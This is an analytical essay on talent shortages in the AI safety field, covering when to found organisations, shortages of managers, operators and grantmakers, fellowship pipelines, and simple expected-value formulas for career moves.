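The investor expects a profit of $2.1 million, nearly half of which comes from the harmful outcome. For AI risk work, the expected value is 2 + 4 − 4 = 2. If the founder would otherwise do research worth 3, they should not found the company. Without the chance of harm, founding it would be worth 6 and they should go ahead.

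More generally, let $G$ be the expected good, $c$ the value of the work the founder gives up, $H$ the size of the possible harm and $q$ its probability. Founding makes sense when

$$G - qH > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \frac{G - c}{H}.$$

In the example, $q$ must be below 1.5%. Kidd counts two doubtful start-ups against 150 good organisations, or 1.3%, which is just under that limit. The closeness is a coincidence, since the other numbers in the example are made up. But even a low rate of harmful start-ups can be too high if each one does enough harm.

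Kidd thinks start-ups can rarely do much harm, because so many people are already working to make AI more capable that one more small company hardly matters. His main exceptions are a new frontier AI company and an advocacy group that damages the cause. He seems right about most testing and training organisations. If the worst outcome is –50, founding makes sense as long as the probability of that outcome is below 6%. For a company like Anthropic, $G$ and $H$ are so large that what its founders gave up is trivial by comparison. The decision then depends almost entirely on these two quantities, which nobody can measure.

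Founders also have to worry about what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten people independently consider the same harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly thinking it's a good idea. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Someone who finds a promising gap should therefore ask whether other people considered filling it and decided against it. Funders and incubators can provide some protection because they've often heard similar proposals.

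### Whether founders are scarce

None of this shows whether the field has too few founders. In April 2026, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reviewed about three years of posts and documents and found no solid evidence of a shortage. Everything it found on the subject relied on anecdotes or reasoning from vague information. Its author guessed that the field could use more founders, but thought it might equally have enough potential founders and too little support for them. That guess isn't independent of Kidd's view, because much of the review relies on what he and MATS have published.

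The review also guessed that people start a few dozen AI safety organisations a year at most, that fewer survive, and that perhaps only a few have much effect. McAleese's growth rates imply a similar number, a net gain of about 24 organisations in the year before his count. Neither figure shows how many organisations there should be.

Incubators could provide much better evidence. If good founders are scarce, incubators should have empty places despite having plenty of applicants, and funders should have money set aside for projects that nobody suitable has offered to start. If support is scarce, incubators should be turning away people they would have liked to accept. It would also help to know how many new organisations survive for three years, and what happened to the applicants incubators narrowly rejected. If many of them founded something successful anyway, incubators probably add little.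 If most went back to ordinary jobs and left their ideas unused, a few more places might be worth a lot.

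## Managers, operators and grantmakers

A founder who succeeds soon needs other people to hire and manage staff, keep the accounts and raise money. Research groups, lobbying groups and start-ups all depend on this work. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* (2026) describes the senior jobs. A chief operating officer decides how an organisation hires, pays and manages people, then builds the systems to do it. A chief of staff takes over some of a leader's work, such as running a hiring round. Recruiting leads look for candidates and design tests for them, and programme managers plan and run fellowships or events. Grantmakers, who usually work for a funder, look for promising projects, judge the people behind them and recommend how much to give.

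In two surveys that 80,000 Hours cites, one its own and one by a grantmaker, organisations said that senior management and operations posts were the hardest to fill. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Conor Barnes, 2025), 80,000 Hours' summary of a 2025 survey, reports that respondents had trouble hiring chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand AI. Only the first of these is a management job, so the shortage of managers may be one of several.

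### Clay's feedback loop

Christopher Clay argued in August 2025 that the field's entry programmes make the shortage worse. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who don't want to be researchers, so newcomers see research as the way in. The research fellowships accept fewer than one applicant in 20. Fellows can later show employers that they care about AI risk, so employers favour them even for jobs that involve no research. Other people can't get the experience that would prove their commitment, and the next newcomers conclude that they should also apply for research fellowships.

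People who narrowly miss a research fellowship may be better suited to the jobs than those who get one. Clay thinks someone at the 94th percentile for research, just short of a fellowship, could well be at the 99th for government work or advocacy. Using fellowships to choose people for these jobs would be like filling all three posts in the example with Ana, Ben and Cho from research scores alone.

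Clay admits that his evidence is thin. He spent about 30 hours on the project, talked to about two dozen people, and rated his confidence as medium at best. He reports a strong consensus that other roles had become more important to recruit for than research, but does not say what he asked or how many people agreed. The survey he cites covered 25 leaders in effective altruism as a whole, some of whom may not have been thinking about AI. Clay had also spent six months applying for fellowships without success, so he knew the problem first-hand but was not a neutral observer.

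Clay imagined two candidates for a senior job managing people. One went through MATS, became a researcher and rose to research manager. The other has a business degree, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety in mid-career. Clay thought many employers would consider the first more committed. In the comments, an experienced hiring manager said they would also choose the first, but because they could teach a researcher to manage people adequately and couldn't teach the other candidate enough technical knowledge to set priorities well. A former civil servant agreed. Their argument is strong for jobs that involve running research teams, but it hardly applies to fundraising, events or campaigning.

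The same hiring manager said that applicants who care about the mission can easily show it. But they also said MATS helps candidates because employers know what it is and what doing well there looks like. The manager had hired four people from less familiar backgrounds, and thought they might have missed two or three of them if the person reading the CV hadn't understood why it was impressive. So Clay may be right about the loop even if employers mostly use fellowships to judge ability.

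Kairos and Constellation made a similar case in April 2026 when they announced a three-month residency for generalists, people who can run many kinds of project. They estimated that the field had a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, a ratio of roughly ten to one. Their estimates for fellows in training that year give a ratio of seven or eight to one. The imbalance in training therefore roughly matches the existing mix of jobs, and doesn't by itself show a shortage. Their more worrying figure is that the few programmes for field-builders lead to only 5 to 10 hires a year. The residency aimed to place most participants who wanted jobs within a year of its end in August 2026, so it's too early to judge whether it worked.

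### Committed juniors and uncommitted seniors

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders, is also the broadest review of who is hard to hire. Its author drew on published posts and documents, five interviews with senior operations staff, and conversations with several other people in the field. The author had been in AI safety for only four months and took much of the section on grantmakers from posts by Coefficient Giving staff. The review is a good guide to what insiders believe but offers little evidence on whether they are right.

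The review divides operations into "hard" work, such as finance and law, and "soft" work, such as running programmes. For hard operations, an organisation can hire people who have never thought about AI risk, such as an accountant. For soft operations, employers usually want someone who already knows the field, and the review found such people especially scarce at senior level. Employers often have to choose between junior candidates who care about AI risk and experienced ones who don't. Without a head of operations, an organisation may be unable to take on several researchers it could otherwise hire.

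Recruiters want evidence that a candidate makes good strategic decisions about AI safety, but people outside the field have few chances to make any, which 80,000 Hours calls a chicken-and-egg problem. Experienced professionals also have families and good salaries, and less time for courses and conferences. Some organisations therefore promote their own junior staff. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the leaders on strategy, for instance by drawing up a budget that allows for very advanced AI arriving soon.

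BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that hiring managers mainly wanted people who could lead work independently. MATS found a shortage of research mentors, which is much the same problem.

### Why hundreds of people apply and the post stays empty

According to Kairos and Constellation, an advertisement for a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. An advertisement for a non-research job may attract hundreds of applicants, but only zero to five who meet the basic requirements of commitment to the mission, knowledge of the field and general competence.

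Asking for several uncommon things at once can produce this result. Suppose that 300 people apply for a senior post. A fifth of them have helped run a growing organisation, a fifth know AI safety well, and a fifth have the judgement the employer wants. If the three qualities are unrelated, the number of people with all of them is

$$300 \times 0.2^3 = 2.4.$$

If experienced managers are less likely than others to know the field, the number is even lower. But an employer willing to teach the field after hiring would have 12 candidates. The two or three who meet every requirement may also get offers elsewhere, which 80,000 Hours says is common.

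Employers also set a minimum standard and leave the post empty if nobody meets it. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads grantmaking on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that the organisation routinely hired fewer people than planned. It had just extended a deadline to 24 May because it had too few applications. A rejected applicant later posted the email they received, which said more than 1,500 people had applied, and concluded that the shortage was imaginary.

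Both statements can be true, since 1,500 applications may include very few good ones. But "insufficient applications" is misleading to people deciding whether to apply. If each applicant spent two hours on the form, the total was 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. It would have been more useful to say what kind of applicant was missing.

Several commenters asked why Coefficient didn't hire the next-best person. Muehlhauser answered that managers' time was also scarce and that a weak hire would use up much of it. Someone replied that this hardly justified leaving millions of dollars unspent for a year. Who is right depends on how well Coefficient can tell a weak candidate from a good one with an unusual CV. If its tests are as unreliable as MATS's have been, some of the people it rejects would do the job well, and a paid trial of a few months would probably do less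 harm than leaving the post empty.

### Organisers from other movements

The review said there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside AI safety, apart from people who organise effective altruism groups. One commenter found this astounding and pointed to the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that is more than 130 years old, has about four million members and runs chapters in every state. Labour, religious, health and voter registration movements also have decades of experience, and the commenter thought tens of thousands of people worked in such roles. The commenter added that if AI safety organisations would rather hire people they already know, they should at least not say that nobody else exists.

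The review's author earlier told another reader that such people exist but are hard to find, because they don't share a job title or professional community. That isn't very convincing, since a recruiter could start with the staff pages of large campaign groups.

The better defence is that some of these jobs require knowledge an outsider lacks. Someone who chooses research fellows needs to know which research is promising. The review's author had already organised an effective altruism group but still needed a mentor and six months of full-time training to become a field-builder. But several people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist roles in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years or decades. Some leaders in Barnes's survey also said a short course could be enough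 for a capable person with one to three years of relevant experience, except in technical research.

If they're right, organisations have been putting the wrong requirement first when they hire. A union organiser could run local groups or a volunteer programme after a few weeks of reading, while a colleague who knows the research chooses the speakers and the curriculum. Organisations could easily test this by hiring a few such people and comparing their work after a year with that of juniors promoted from inside.

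### Too few people to give the money away

The review repeats an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker, that 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers and distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Hazell spent about 20 minutes on the estimate. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, published in August 2026, says that Coefficient alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to give over $1 billion in 2026. Donations from people who own shares in AI companies could add billions more.

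Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient to give out more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, he says, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. In a comment on his post, the blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use an extra $10 million straight away. He also said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people, sometimes including him, for a month or two to give away millions, and that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too. Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient had higher standards for each extra dollar, that some groups wanted to depend on it less, and that other requests were waiting for review.

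He also said most of the new staff's time would go to active grantmaking, in which the funder decides what is missing and looks for someone to start it. Hazell did something like this when he suggested that IAPS, until then a research organisation, run a policy fellowship. IAPS had already considered the idea, but his encouragement and a grant led it to go ahead.

One commenter divided about 1,400 workers in the field by 50 grantmakers and got 28 each, which seemed manageable. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that what matters is how many people could work in AI safety if somebody found and funded them. That's a fair point, but it makes the case for more grantmakers depend on how well active grantmaking works. Coefficient reports some successes, but the public evidence is mostly anecdotes chosen by the people who made the grants. Another commenter thought that with plenty of money and few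 strong applicants, grantmakers should perhaps do the missing work themselves.

As a rough estimate of what one more grantmaker is worth, suppose that a year of their work prevents a one-year delay to $30 million in grants, enough to employ 150 people for a year at $200,000 each. If work done a year later is worth 10% less, preventing the delay is worth 15 years of work. This falls to 3.75 years of an average researcher's work if half of those people would have done something equally useful anyway and the extra projects are half as good as an average researcher's work. On these assumptions, an average researcher would do more good as a grantmaker, but one who produces five times the average would not. If the delay reduces the value of the work by less than about 2.7%, even the average researcher should stay in research. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years would estimate a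 reduction well above 10%.

It's less clear how much experience a grantmaker needs. 80,000 Hours says that people usually have to build up knowledge and judgement in other jobs first. Muehlhauser says that graduates can often do the generalist jobs, and cites four colleagues who gave out a lot of money in their first 18 months, though the amount doesn't show whether the grants were good. A grantmaker who had started young, and who was interviewed anonymously for the review, defended hiring young people who share the mission. They argued that a senior person would often give up too much valuable work elsewhere, and that even years of advocacy teach people little about which campaigns succeed.

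### Coefficient's case for capacity-building

Some of Coefficient's staff want people to leave research and policy jobs for field-building, which they call capacity-building. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) argues that one person can bring in others who then spend their careers on AI risk, as in the BlueDot example. Bergal thinks many of the people that organisations such as METR, Redwood Research, RAND and Anthropic's safety teams are now hiring could start a capacity-building organisation or join one early, and would have more impact there.

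The main evidence that careers can be changed on purpose is Coefficient's 2023 survey, the source of the 60% figure that 80,000 Hours also uses. Coefficient asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. Respondents could name any influence, including personal ones such as a partner.

| Influence | Share of respondents who listed it |
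|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI risk and rationality | 11% |
| LessWrong | 4% |
| MATS | 2% |

The 60% are the respondents who listed at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. Bergal warns that the sample was improvised, that some respondents came through those organisations, and that people may have thought of Coefficient's grantees because Coefficient was asking. The answers mostly concern 2020 to 2022, when MATS was tiny. Bergal adds stories from nine people, including Neel Nanda and Marius Hobbhahn, but chose them partly to make the point.

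Even if the answers are accurate, they don't show that a METR employee should resign. Students run most university groups, the most common influence on the list, and the field loses very little research when they do this work. Bergal admits having no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work and offers an intuition instead.

Coefficient has a stake in the conclusion. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and needs good people to fund. Its grantees include Constellation, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that Coefficient is its main funder, so its report that leaders across the field think many people in direct work should move to field-building is only partly independent support. But Bergal favored capacity-building before at least some of that stake existed. Bergal used to split the week between technical grants and capacity-building, and switched fully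 to capacity-building because it seemed several times more valuable.

The views of Redwood's leaders are stronger evidence, because Redwood could lose staff if people took the advice. Its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, didn't know how many of the people Bergal had in mind could do the work, but thought that those who could should strongly consider it. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, agreed that the field does too little of it. He put more weight on researchers spending part of their time on it, because doing either kind of work helps with the other.

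Bringing in the wrong people can also do harm. Bergal mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder and effective altruism donor later convicted of fraud, but thinks the benefits have been much larger. Recruits may also arrive too late to matter. One commenter guessed that half of those who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. The reply was that new people, even some university students, often do useful work within a year. That makes sense for policy and operations, but is less reassuring for research because AI systems also improve during that year.

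### When a capable researcher should move

For a researcher who could become a manager, the comparative advantage argument gives a fairly simple test. Suppose the job is to manage $n$ researchers, and that this person would raise each one's output by a fraction $g$, while the next-best candidate would raise it by $h$. If the person's own research is worth $r$ times that of an average team member, they should move when

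$$n(g - h) > r.$$

With a team of eight, an average researcher needs to be 12.5 percentage points better than the next candidate. Someone who produces three times the average needs to be 37.5 points better, and few managers could outperform a competent rival by that much. If the post would otherwise stay empty, $h$ is zero or negative, because the researchers would have to do the administration themselves.

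The formula assumes the person would be good at the job, but many great researchers would not be. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that organisations sometimes make a researcher take over as leader out of duty, which hides the vacancy. The review notes that people can also be great research managers without being great researchers, so someone with an average publication record may have much more to offer as a manager than their colleagues realise.

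80,000 Hours repeats advice from Jake McKinnon, who led Stanford's effective altruism group: "If you think you'd be good at almost anything, do fieldbuilding." This is consistent with specialisation, as in the example where Ana took the policy post, because versatile people give up less by leaving research than people who can do nothing else as well. 80,000 Hours makes an exception for people who could do outstanding direct work, which can also attract newcomers. A professor who enjoys teaching may bring dozens of students into the field without giving up research.

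Researchers can also keep shaping research by becoming grantmakers. One commenter on *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, a 2025 post by Coefficient's Jake Mendel, thought Mendel had done far more for theory and interpretability by funding dozens of projects than he could have as a researcher. That is one person's opinion, but it describes the kind of grantmaker to look for, someone who knows a research area well enough to find good people whom other funders have missed.

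Moving back to direct work may be difficult. 80,000 Hours says it is generally easier to move from direct work into field-building than the reverse, and that field-building jobs pay less on average and impress fewer employers outside AI safety. This is a reason to try the work before resigning, for example by running a workshop or helping to choose fellows. The difficulty of returning matters less to someone who expects AI to take over much of research within a few years, because their research skills would lose value anyway.

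A researcher with an offer can also ask how long the post has been open, how many candidates reached the final round and what the organisation will do if they decline. If the organisation has a good second choice, the researcher can usually stay where they are. But if it has searched properly for six months and will otherwise cancel a programme, even quite a good researcher should probably take the job.
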